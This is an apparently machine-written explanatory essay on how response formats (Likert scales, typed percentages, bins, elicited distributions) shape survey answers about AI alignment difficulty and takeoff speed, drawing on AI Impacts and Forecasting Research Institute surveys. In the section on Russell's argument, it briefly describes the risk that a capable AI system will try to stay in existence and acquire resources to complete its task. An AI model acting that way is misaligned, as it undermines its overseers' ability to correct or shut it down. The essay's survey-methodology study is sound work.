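# Response formats for contested alignment questions: point probabilities, Likert scales and elicited distributions

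## The formats, and the same questions written in each

A response format is the form that an answer to a survey question must take. People may be asked to tick a verbal option, type a percentage, choose a band of percentages, or spread probability over a range of values. Researchers have used all of these to collect opinions on how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence will be and how quickly it will develop, and some now put the same questions to language models. Format effects are differences in answers that come from the response format and not from a difference in belief. They can reach several orders of magnitude, so the choice of format matters.

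Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are two disputed subjects that recur in these surveys. Alignment difficulty is how hard it will be to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to be enough, while others doubt that anyone will solve the problem in time. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability or technology advances once AI reaches roughly human level. A slow takeoff would take decades, while in a fast one AI would far exceed human ability within months or a few years.

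No outcome that everyone accepts will soon settle either subject. Nobody can time a takeoff before it starts, and the start is usually defined as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest large survey of AI researchers, gives 2042 as the year by which they see a 50% chance of HLMI. If HLMI arrives that year, a forecast about the thirty years after it will stay open until 2072. Alignment difficulty is harder to settle, because people disagree about what would count as evidence. If an advanced system behaves well for years, one observer can conclude that the problem was easy and another that the system has not yet faced the situation in which it fails.

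Survey designers cannot use expert agreement in place of a known outcome either. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they disagreed about timelines, and the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier laboratories. Designers therefore cannot grade answers on these subjects for accuracy and have to check instead whether people give compatible answers when the format changes, which is a weaker test.

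### The survey programmes

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. According to Portfolio, the project ran the fourth round in December 2024, sent 19,874 invitations, included 1,580 people in the analysis and published the results in September 2026.

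The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with questions on nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute also put some of the questions to college graduates in a separate public survey.

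The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the same institute began in June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. The panel consists of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

These programmes draw on different kinds of knowledge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, notes that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The tournament and the panel include people the institute chose for their forecasting record. The institute also asks about shorter periods, so some of its questions now have known outcomes, though the long-range questions about extinction remain open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

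### Probability, odds and distributions

Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. To illustrate the basic terms, suppose a single person gives both answers.

A probability p is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, for how likely a claim is. The odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even chance has log-odds of zero. For the two-year claim, p is 0.10, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9, and the log-odds are ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2. For the thirty-year claim, p is 0.60, the odds are 3 to 2, and the log-odds are about +0.4.

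Log-odds spread out the two ends of the percentage scale. A drop from 10% to 1% is 9 percentage points and a drop from 1% to 0.1% is only 0.9, but in log-odds they are almost the same size, about 2.4 and 2.3.

Let T be the number of years between HLMI and the vastly better AI. The cumulative distribution function F(t) is the probability that T is no more than t years, so for this person F(2) = 0.10 and F(30) = 0.60. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so two years is the person's 10% quantile and thirty years is the 60% quantile. The median, or 50% quantile, is between two and thirty years, but the two answers do not determine where. The remaining 40% covers longer delays and the possibility that such AI never arrives.

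A designer can collect points on this curve by giving respondents dates and asking for probabilities (fixed-years questions) or by giving them probabilities and asking for dates (fixed-probabilities questions). A person with one settled curve in mind would give points on the same curve either way.

Someone who gives a distribution over T divides 100% among the delays that could occur, whereas someone who answers "10%, but it could be anything from 3% to 25%" describes how unsure she is of her own probability. Published charts often add a confidence interval around the average answer, which shows how precisely the survey estimates that average. Grace and colleagues warn that their interval for HLMI narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because the researchers' predictions had converged.

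### One question in four formats

A Likert scale is an ordered set of verbal options. A point probability is a single number between 0% and 100%. For a binned probability, the respondent ticks a range instead of typing a number. An elicited distribution assigns probabilities across all the values a quantity could take. Here is a question on each subject in each format.

| Format | Alignment difficulty | Takeoff speed |
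|---|---|---|
| Likert option | How hard is the alignment problem next to the others that AI researchers work on? *Much easier / Easier / As hard as other problems / Harder / Much harder* | How fast will AI improve after HLMI, compared to today? *Much slower / Slower / As fast as today / Faster / Much faster* |
| Point probability | When HLMI first exists, how likely is it that its developers can reliably make it pursue the goals they intend? ___% | Assume that HLMI will exist. How likely is it that AI vastly better than humans at all professions will exist within two years of that point? ___% |
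| Binned probability | The same question, with the options *0–20% / 21–40% / 41–60% / 61–80% / 81–100%* | The same question, with the same five options |
| Elicited distribution | How many researcher-years of further work will developers need before they can do this reliably? Give the number that you think has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being enough, or write "never". | How many years after HLMI will the vastly better AI exist? Give the number of years by which you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, or write "never". |

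The difficulty options, the two-year takeoff question and the five percentage bands follow the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The other wordings are illustrations. Before the difficulty question, AI Impacts showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system with a badly specified goal may push whatever the goal omits to extreme values, giving people what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

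In 2023, 36% of respondents called Russell's problem "harder" than other problems in AI and 21% called it "much harder". The answers show which way opinion leans, but not how much harder respondents think the problem is or which other problems they had in mind. A researcher who expects alignment to take three times as long as a typical research problem and a researcher who thinks it insoluble may both tick "much harder". The answers also don't show how uncertain respondents are. Someone torn between "easier" and "much harder" may settle on the middle option, the same one chosen by people who firmly believe that alignment is an average problem.

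A typed percentage has a fixed meaning, so analysts can compare answers, combine them and, once an outcome is known, score them. But an answer of 10% to the takeoff question leaves most of the person's view unrecorded. One respondent who gives it may expect the vastly better AI in year five and another in year two hundred. AI Impacts therefore asks about thirty years as well as two.

The gap between the probability of success and the difficulty of the problem is wider for alignment. A respondent may give a low probability of success because the problem looks deep, or because it looks manageable but competing developers seem likely to rush. Answers to questions about catastrophe depend on even more factors. AI Impacts comes closest with a question on the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.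 A respondent who thinks alignment is very hard could still give a low probability if they expect governments to stop dangerous projects in time. The answer reflects both how hard the respondent thinks alignment is and what they expect people to do about it.

Bins spare respondents from having to choose between 12% and 15%, but the lost detail matters most near 0% and 100%. According to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, an eightfold difference. With the five bands above, both answers would fall in 0–20%, as would the 5% median for AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023. An analyst who wants an average also has to assign each bin a single value, usually its midpoint, which would turn 0.38% into 10%.

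An elicited distribution gives the most information of the three formats. From a full curve for the takeoff question, an analyst can work out the point probability for two years and the right bin, but neither of those answers is enough to recover the curve. Respondents rarely supply a full curve. AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, to each person's three pairs and average the curves. The shape between the points, and especially the tail beyond the last one, therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices. A distribution also requires a measurable quantity. Takeoff can be measured in years, but researcher-years are only a rough proxy for difficulty, since a single insight might replace a decade of labour.

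### Telling a format effect from other differences

When two surveys in different formats give different results, the format is only one possible cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University. It used a version of AI Impacts' general extinction question, but people ticked bins instead of typing a percentage. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% bin. The AI researchers who typed their answers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The bins may have contributed to the gap, but this comparison can't isolate their effect because the surveys differed in other ways. The paper notes that the audience had chosen to attend and came from a different population, that its question had an extra qualification, and that more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

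Random assignment rules out most of those rival explanations. AI Impacts gives fixed-years questions to a random half of its respondents and fixed-probabilities questions to the other half, and each person gets the same type throughout. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the project sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so one survey can include several versions of the same question. If the answers of two random groups from the same pool differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the question.

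A difference between answers may still come from the wording rather than the response format. Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the point at which machines could take over every occupation. AI Impacts collects both dates with three year-probability pairs, so the response format cannot explain the 56-year gap. Grace and colleagues, who found a gap of about seventy years in 2023, suggest some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question came after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

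### Events, quantities, comparisons and attitudes

Before choosing a format, a designer has to know what kind of claim the answer will be.

A point probability suits an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "Vastly better AI exists within two years of HLMI", provided that people can agree on what "vastly better" means. Bins are enough when the reader needs only a rough level and the probability is unlikely to be tiny.

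A question about a quantity has many possible answers, so it is best answered with a distribution, or at least several quantiles. A single best guess of ten years could come from someone who is sure of it or from someone who would not be surprised by one year or a hundred. But surveys often report only the median. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. These years allow the groups to be compared but do not show how uncertain any forecaster was.

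Comparisons such as "harder than other problems" fit a Likert scale, as long as the question specifies the basis for comparison. They can also be rewritten as events whose probability respondents estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study whose participants estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. That wording replaces "much faster" with a threefold acceleration over a known period, although someone would still have to judge how much progress occurred in those six years.

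An attitude is a preference or a degree of concern, so there is no fact to assign a probability to. When AI Impacts asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research, options from "much less" to "much more" are the natural format. Attitudes can be misread as forecasts, however. In the fourth survey, 83% of respondents saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with wrongly set goals. It does not follow that they think the second scenario is less harmful or less likely. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can cause concern because it is probable, disastrous or both, and that the answers do not separate these reasons.

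Some questions mix formats. AI Impacts asks researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The answer is a distribution over verbal categories that each respondent has to interpret. AI Impacts also asks how likely an argument for explosive progress is to be "broadly correct". Researchers answer on a verbal probability scale, a set of ordered options such as "unlikely" and "about even chance", here with the five percentage bands attached. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance". No event would show that the argument had been broadly correct, even though the bands make the answers look precise.

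A question about takeoff speed mostly keeps its meaning when the format changes, because the point probability, the bins and the distribution can all refer to the same number of years. With alignment difficulty, the format changes what is being measured. The Likert scale compares alignment with other research problems, the percentage is the probability of an event that depends on what developers do, and the distribution covers an amount of work. Two people who agree completely about alignment would give answers in these formats that can't be compared, so a designer who wants to measure a format effect on this subject first has to use the same claim in every format.

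## Using Likert and verbal scales

AI Impacts measures opinion on alignment difficulty with Likert scales. For takeoff speed, it uses both a verbal probability scale and typed percentages, but the questions differ in too many other ways to allow a comparison of the two formats.

### Alignment difficulty after Russell's argument

Respondents first read Stuart Russell's argument in his own words. Russell's main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He gives two reasons. First, the goal people give a system may not match human values, which are very hard to define. Second, any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

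Respondents then see three questions, each with five options: whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is compared with those other problems. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,274 researchers answered the last question. Of these, 3% chose "much easier", 10% "easier", 30% "as hard", 36% "harder" and 21% "much harder".

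The chance that alignment fails depends on how much work the problem needs and how much people do in time. Let D be the amount of work needed to solve it, and W the amount that developers complete before they build a system capable of serious harm. Alignment fails if D is greater than W, so the probability of failure is P(D > W). The survey question compares D with the work that other problems need and leaves out W, so the 57% doesn't imply that alignment will probably fail.

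Suppose two researchers both expect alignment to take ten years, twice as long as a typical problem in AI, and both tick "harder". If one of them expects dangerous systems in thirty years and the other expects them in five, the first might put the chance of failure at 5% and the second at 80%. An easy problem can also go unsolved if nobody works on it. The survey's results show that rating alignment as difficult can be very different from thinking catastrophe is likely. The median answer to the AI Impacts question about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI was only 10%.

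The difficulty question also presupposes that there is a problem. On the first of the three questions, about 66 of 1,322 people (5%) answered that it was "not a real problem". Only 48 fewer people answered the difficulty question, so some of those 66 probably rated the difficulty of a problem they had just dismissed. One of them might tick "much easier" because there is nothing to solve, and another "as hard" to avoid taking a position. A designer could let these respondents skip the question.

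Answers also depend heavily on what respondents are asked to compare. Although 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. A researcher could hold both views by thinking the problem important but too early to make progress on. On a separate question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it has now. That question used current effort, not other AI problems, as the comparison, and its definition of safety research was much broader than Russell's problem, including policy research and work on making algorithms easier to interpret. The reported share of AI researchers who favour more work on alignment could therefore be 31% or 70%, depending on the question chosen.

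In Portfolio's account of the fourth survey, 72% of respondents want more or much more safety research. The account gives no results for the three questions on Russell's argument, so the 2023 answers remain the reference point for those.

### Two ways of asking about explosive progress

On takeoff, AI Impacts asks each researcher one of three questions, chosen at random. One is the question about AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The other two ask about technological progress accelerating tenfold or more, which Grace and colleagues discuss as an "intelligence explosion".

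The verbal version asks respondents how likely an argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts reports that of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 9% chose "quite likely", 20% "likely", 24% "about even chance", 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". The median answer was "about even chance" (41–60%).

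In the numerical version, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and type the chance that machine intelligence will make technology improve dramatically faster worldwide (for example, tenfold) within two years and within thirty. The median answers from about 300 people were 20% and 80%.

The 41–60% band and the 20% median can't be compared directly to test whether words draw higher answers than numbers, because the verbal question is about five years and the numerical one is about two and thirty. The comparison needs an estimate of how the numerical group would have answered for five years. If the probability rises by the same amount each year between the two medians, the estimate is about 26%, which belongs in the "unlikely" band. If it rises by the same amount each time the number of years doubles, the estimate is about 40%, on the border with "about even chance". The size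 of the apparent format effect therefore depends on an assumption about how the probability rises, which nobody in the survey made.

The two five-year periods may also start at different times. In the argument, five years is the time the feedback loop takes, and the loop starts when AI systems do nearly all research and development. In the numerical question, the five years start at HLMI, which AI Impacts defines by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Companies could take years to hand research over to machines that could already do it, or they could automate research before machines could do every other task.

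The two questions also concern different claims. The argument is only that the feedback loop *could* cause the acceleration, so a respondent might find the argument broadly correct and still consider the acceleration unlikely. The numerical question is whether the acceleration will happen, but tenfold is only an example of a dramatic increase, so someone who expects a fivefold increase may count that too. Respondents to the verbal question have also just read a case for explosive progress, and the other group has not. In a fair test, respondents would give the chance of a tenfold acceleration within five years of HLMI, and the only difference would be whether they ticked a word or typed a number.

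Reporting only the median band does not show how close the median is to the next band. Grace and colleagues describe the results on the intelligence explosion as remarkably stable, and the median answer to the verbal question was in the same band in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. In 2023, however, 47% of the 299 respondents chose one of the two lower options. If about ten more had done so, the reported median would have dropped to 21–40%. A different random sample of the same size could easily have produced that result, because the standard error of the 47% is about three percentage points. More than 60 people would have had to move up to "likely" to raise the median.

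### What people mean by "unlikely"

The percentage bands beside AI Impacts' verbal options vary between survey questions. In 2023 it added a question on whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, with options similar to those in the question on explosive progress but different percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary of probability terms in its reports, and it defines some of the same words differently from both questions.

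| Position on the scale | Explosive progress | AI's reasons in 2028 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Quite unlikely: 0–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Second | Unlikely: 21–40% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Middle | About even chance: 41–60% | Even odds: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Fourth | Likely: 61–80% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
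| Highest | Quite likely: 81–100% | Very likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |

A researcher who gives both claims in the AI Impacts survey a 15% chance should tick "quite unlikely" for the first and "unlikely" for the second. A reader who sees only the words would conclude that she finds the second more probable. Where the cuts between categories fall can also influence which answer people choose.

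When a scale uses words without numbers, readers have to decide for themselves what probability each term means. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions allow, and their answers differed widely. Some of the variation correlated with their political outlook and their views on climate change. This is a particular concern for AI risk, where a sceptic and a pessimist may each read the same survey result as supporting their own opinion.

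Budescu and colleagues repeated the research in 24 countries for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014) and again found that readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. These experiments do not show how large the error would be in an AI survey, because they tested people who read probability words, whereas survey respondents choose them. The results do suggest printing the numerical ranges both in the question and in any report of the answers.

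Some surveys still use only verbal scales. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews of 103 AI researchers. When asked whether an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. "Somewhat plausible" might mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another. It might not express a probability at all, since people also call a scenario plausible when they can imagine how it could happen.

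Linda van der Gaag and colleagues designed a scale that shows words and numbers together without forcing people into bands. They describe it in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999). They needed a large number of probabilities from cancer specialists for a computer model of oesophageal cancer, far more than the specialists could have worked out one at a time with slower methods. Each question appeared as a short piece of ordinary text beside a vertical line. The line had percentages on one side and seven verbal labels on the other:

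- certain (100%)
- probable (85%)
- expected (75%)
- fifty-fifty (50%)
- uncertain (25%)
- improbable (15%)
- impossible (0%)

The specialists could mark any point on the line, including between two labels. Someone who thinks in words can start from "improbable" and adjust, and the analyst still gets a number. The labels are unevenly spaced because the designers placed them where people tend to locate those words. The scale is too coarse for questions about extinction because it has no label between 0% and 15%. Some people also take "uncertain" to mean that they know little, rather than that the probability is 25%, so a survey on AI would need to test the labels first.

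### Why averaging the options is unsafe

Analysts often number the options of a Likert scale from 1 to 5 and report the mean. If everyone in group A ticks the third option, while half of group B ticks the first and half ticks the fourth, group A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. Numbering the options 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 keeps them in the same order but gives group B the higher mean, 4 against 3.

| Numbers given to the five options | Mean of group A | Mean of group B |
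|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 3 | 4 |

Group A has the higher mean with the first set of numbers and group B with the second, even though the answers are the same. The words on the scale fix only the order of the options, so neither set of numbers is the correct one.

The reason becomes clearer when the mean is written in terms of the gaps between options. Call the numbers c₁ to c₅, and let S₂ be the share of people who tick the second option or a higher one, S₃ the share who tick the third or higher, and so on. Then

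mean = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁)S₂ + (c₃ − c₂)S₃ + (c₄ − c₃)S₄ + (c₅ − c₄)S₅.

In group A, S₂ and S₃ are 100% and S₄ is zero. In group B, all three are 50%. Group A is higher on S₂ and S₃, and group B is higher on S₄. Widening the gap between the third and fourth options raises only group B's mean, because S₄ is zero in group A. When one group is at least as high as the other on every share, its mean is also at least as high, whatever numbers the analyst picks. An analyst can therefore check the shares first and safely rank the two groups if they meet this condition.

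On the alignment scale the gaps are anybody's guess, because "much harder" has no upper limit.

Percentage bands reduce the problem by limiting what each option can mean. In the 2023 question on explosive progress, the average probability would have been 34% if everyone had meant the bottom of the band they ticked, and 54% if everyone had meant the top. The true average lies between the two, provided people chose by the numbers and not by the words. An analyst could not work out these limits from verbal labels alone, such as "quite unlikely" and "quite likely".

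Researchers still compare means on Likert scales. Grace and colleagues gave two random groups slightly different versions of the question on prioritising AI safety research, one of which listed work on bias in AI models as an extra example. The means differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, so they combined the groups. The decision looks reasonable, but similar means don't guarantee similar answers. If the extra example had pushed some people towards "much more" and others towards "much less", the shifts could have cancelled out. Comparing the share of people who chose each option would have revealed this.

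### Agreement bias, the number of options and the middle

Many Likert questions present a statement and ask how much people agree. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Questions that ask directly about the property of interest don't invite this habit. Saris, Revilla, Krosnick and Shaeffer compared the two styles in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010) and found that the direct questions gave better measurements. AI Impacts asks directly how hard the alignment problem is and offers degrees of difficulty as answers.

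Its question about the importance of Russell's argument is less neutral. Respondents choose from two "no" answers and three "yes" answers, with nothing in between. In 2023, 86% chose a "yes" answer, including 32% who called the problem only moderately important. A designer could instead ask how important the problem is, from "not at all" upwards.

The question on explosive progress gives an argument in favour and none against. To test whether this affects answers, a survey could show half its respondents the opposite claim, for example that shortages of computing power or the slow pace of experiments would prevent a tenfold acceleration. Suppose the two halves were comparable, and 60% of one found the original claim likely while 55% of the other found the opposite likely. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least some respondents would be agreeing with whichever claim they read.

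Five options are common, but five is not always the best number. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with different numbers of options. Scales with two, three or four options performed relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity. Results improved up to about seven options, but people's answers became less consistent over time with more than ten. Judging a restaurant you have just visited is much easier than judging the future of AI, so the best number may be lower for alignment questions. Extra options help only when respondents can tell them apart. On a question about alignment difficulty, a sixth option for "probably impossible to solve" would let respondents express a distinct view, whereas "slightly harder" would mainly add another vague term. The order and labels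 of the options also matter, particularly when a language model is answering.

A middle option lets people avoid taking a side they do not hold, but it also attracts people with no opinion. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked follow-up questions of respondents who had chosen "neither/nor" and found that most had meant "don't know". The 30% of AI researchers who called alignment "as hard" as other problems may include many such people. A separate "don't know" option would help show how many.

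A summary can also report a majority on either side, depending on where it counts the middle option. Grace and colleagues write that a majority considered explosive progress quite likely, likely or about an even chance, and in 2023 these options add up to 53%. But 71% chose about an even chance or less. Both totals include the 24% who chose about an even chance.

Respondents who think the outcome will be either very good or very bad have no suitable option on an ordinary scale. Playtech.ro reports that 9.7% of the researchers Cybernews asked expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative. In 2023, AI Impacts had its respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, and on average they gave 9% to "extremely bad". Although the figures are similar, the first is a share of people and the second is an average probability. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of researchers gave some probability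 to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, and 38% gave the extremely bad one at least 10%. If they had been allowed to choose only one outcome, most of their answers would not have shown that concern.

### Where Likert scales work well

Likert scales are quick, and respondents make fewer obvious mistakes with them. The 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts had seven parts and an advertised median completion time of around 15 minutes, which leaves little time for careful numerical forecasts on every subject. A year later, when Grace and colleagues cleaned the typed answers, they found 196 participants who gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Others entered a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. People can also misunderstand a Likert question, but they cannot tick an answer that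 contradicts itself in this way.

Likert scales save respondents more effort as the number of topics grows. In a 2023 survey, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Asking instead for a probability and a severity estimate for each scenario would have required 22 judgements, and many people would probably have given up or guessed. A Likert scale is a sensible first pass for finding out which scenarios worry researchers most. The survey can then ask for probabilities on the few that matter to a decision.

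Likert scales also suit questions about priorities and preferences. AI Impacts, for example, asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity's future. Repeating the same options in each round lets analysts track opinion over time, as long as they report each option separately. Between the 2023 survey and the one that Portfolio describes, support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Merging the two slower options would hide this rise, because their combined share went from 35% to 34%.

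## Asking for a single probability

Likert options can't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, so surveys ask for a percentage. Respondents may type it into a box, set it with a slider or pick it from a list.

### Typed boxes, sliders and lists

A text box doesn't suggest an answer. Respondents can enter 3%, 12.5% or 0.01%, if the software accepts decimals, but someone then has to interpret what they typed. When Grace and colleagues prepared the answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they changed "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20, and removed answers with no clear numerical meaning. Changing "<20" to 20 records the upper limit of the respondent's range as her estimate, although she may believe 3%.

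People also mix up percentages and probabilities between 0 and 1. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, one respondent answered "80" and "70" and another answered "15" and "15", and Bensinger had to decide that they meant percentages. An answer of "1" would have been harder to interpret, since it could mean 1% or certainty. Printing a percent sign beside the answer box prevents this confusion.

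The starting position of a slider's handle can influence the answer. *Where Should I Start?* (Liu and Conrad, 2019) reports four web experiments on this. On 101-point scales, more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started at that value. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect. Hiding the handle until the respondent clicks on the line removes this effect, but more people then skipped the question on the 101-point scales.

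Their long scales included ratings of how warmly people feel towards something, so the size of the effect on an extinction question is unknown. Starting the handle at 50% still looks like a poor choice, because an untouched handle looks the same as a considered answer of 50%. Sliders are also imprecise at the low end. On a phone, a line 300 pixels long has three pixels for each percentage point, and a fingertip covers far more than that.

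A list of preset percentages is quick to answer and the responses need no cleaning, but respondents have to round to the options the designer chose. If the list goes up in steps of ten, a researcher who thinks the probability is 5% has to choose between 0% and 10%. Adding 1%, 2% and 5% solves that problem, though it may also suggest to respondents that low answers are normal.

### Round numbers

Typed answers cluster at a few round values, which survey researchers call heaping. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski reports that people usually answer in steps of one percentage point near 0% and 100%, and in steps of five in between.

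The extinction answers in the AI Impacts surveys also appear to cluster at round numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the quartiles of the December 2024 answers from a chart as 1%, 10% and 25%. Clusters can form for other reasons too. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if inputs such as funding or researcher effort had been halved. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

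Rounding means that a typed "5%" could stand for a range of beliefs:

| How the respondent arrived at "5%" | Beliefs it could stand for |
|---|---|
| Rounded to the nearest whole percent | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Rounded to the nearest multiple of five | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Chose the closest of 1%, 5% and 10% | 3% to 7.5% |
| Chose the closest of the three by ratio | about 2.2% to 7.1% |
| Wanted a number for "unlikely, but not negligible" | No definite limits |

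If people round by ratio, the limits for an answer of 5% are its geometric means with the neighbouring answers, 1% and 10%. These are √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.2% and √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.1%. They suit a person who sees the step from 1% to 2% as equal to the step from 5% to 10%. Even if people round to the nearest multiple of five, an answer of 5% covers a threefold range, from 2.5% to 7.5% (odds of 1 to 39 up to about 1 to 12).

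Critics have suggested that respondents who answer "5%" may believe the probability is far smaller, such as 0.0001%. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that someone with that belief who felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. It accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation for the 5% answers, but it doesn't rule out the case in the last row of the table, where the respondent never had a number to round.

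Two people who both mean exactly 5% can also hold different views. One may have compared AI with other dangerous technologies and settled on 5%. The other may think there is a 10% chance that the main argument for catastrophe is sound, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is. Proof that the argument is sound would raise her answer to 50%.

A respondent's other answers suggest how coarsely she rounds. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, used this to replace each answer with an interval. Someone who answers 5%, 20% and 65% to different questions probably rounds to multiples of five, so her 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5%. Someone who also uses numbers such as 3% and 62% gets a narrower interval. AI Impacts collects enough percentages from each person for a similar analysis.

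Rounding affects the median differently from the mean. If everyone rounds to the nearest multiple of five, people stay in the same order, so a reported median of 5% means that the true median is somewhere between 2.5% and 7.5%. If the true median rose from 7.4% to 7.6%, the reported median would double from 5% to 10%. The reported mean would be at most 2.5 points from the true one, and usually closer, because some people round up and others down.

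### When 50% means "I don't know"

An answer of 50% is ambiguous because, in everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer "50" to a probability question mean that they have no idea. Such answers were more common when people supplied their own number than when they were shown a numerical scale. The two researchers developed the argument with Millstein and Halpern-Felsher in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000).

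Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and likens it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report from 2026. That figure could mean that he weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or that he considers the question too uncertain to favour either side.

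If respondents use 50% to mean "don't know", they raise the average on any question where most answers are low. If s is their share and m is the mean of everyone else's answers, the reported mean is (1 − s)m + 50s. The 2023 mean for the general extinction question was 16.2%. If 10% of the respondents had used 50% to mean "don't know", the mean of the others would be about 12.4%.

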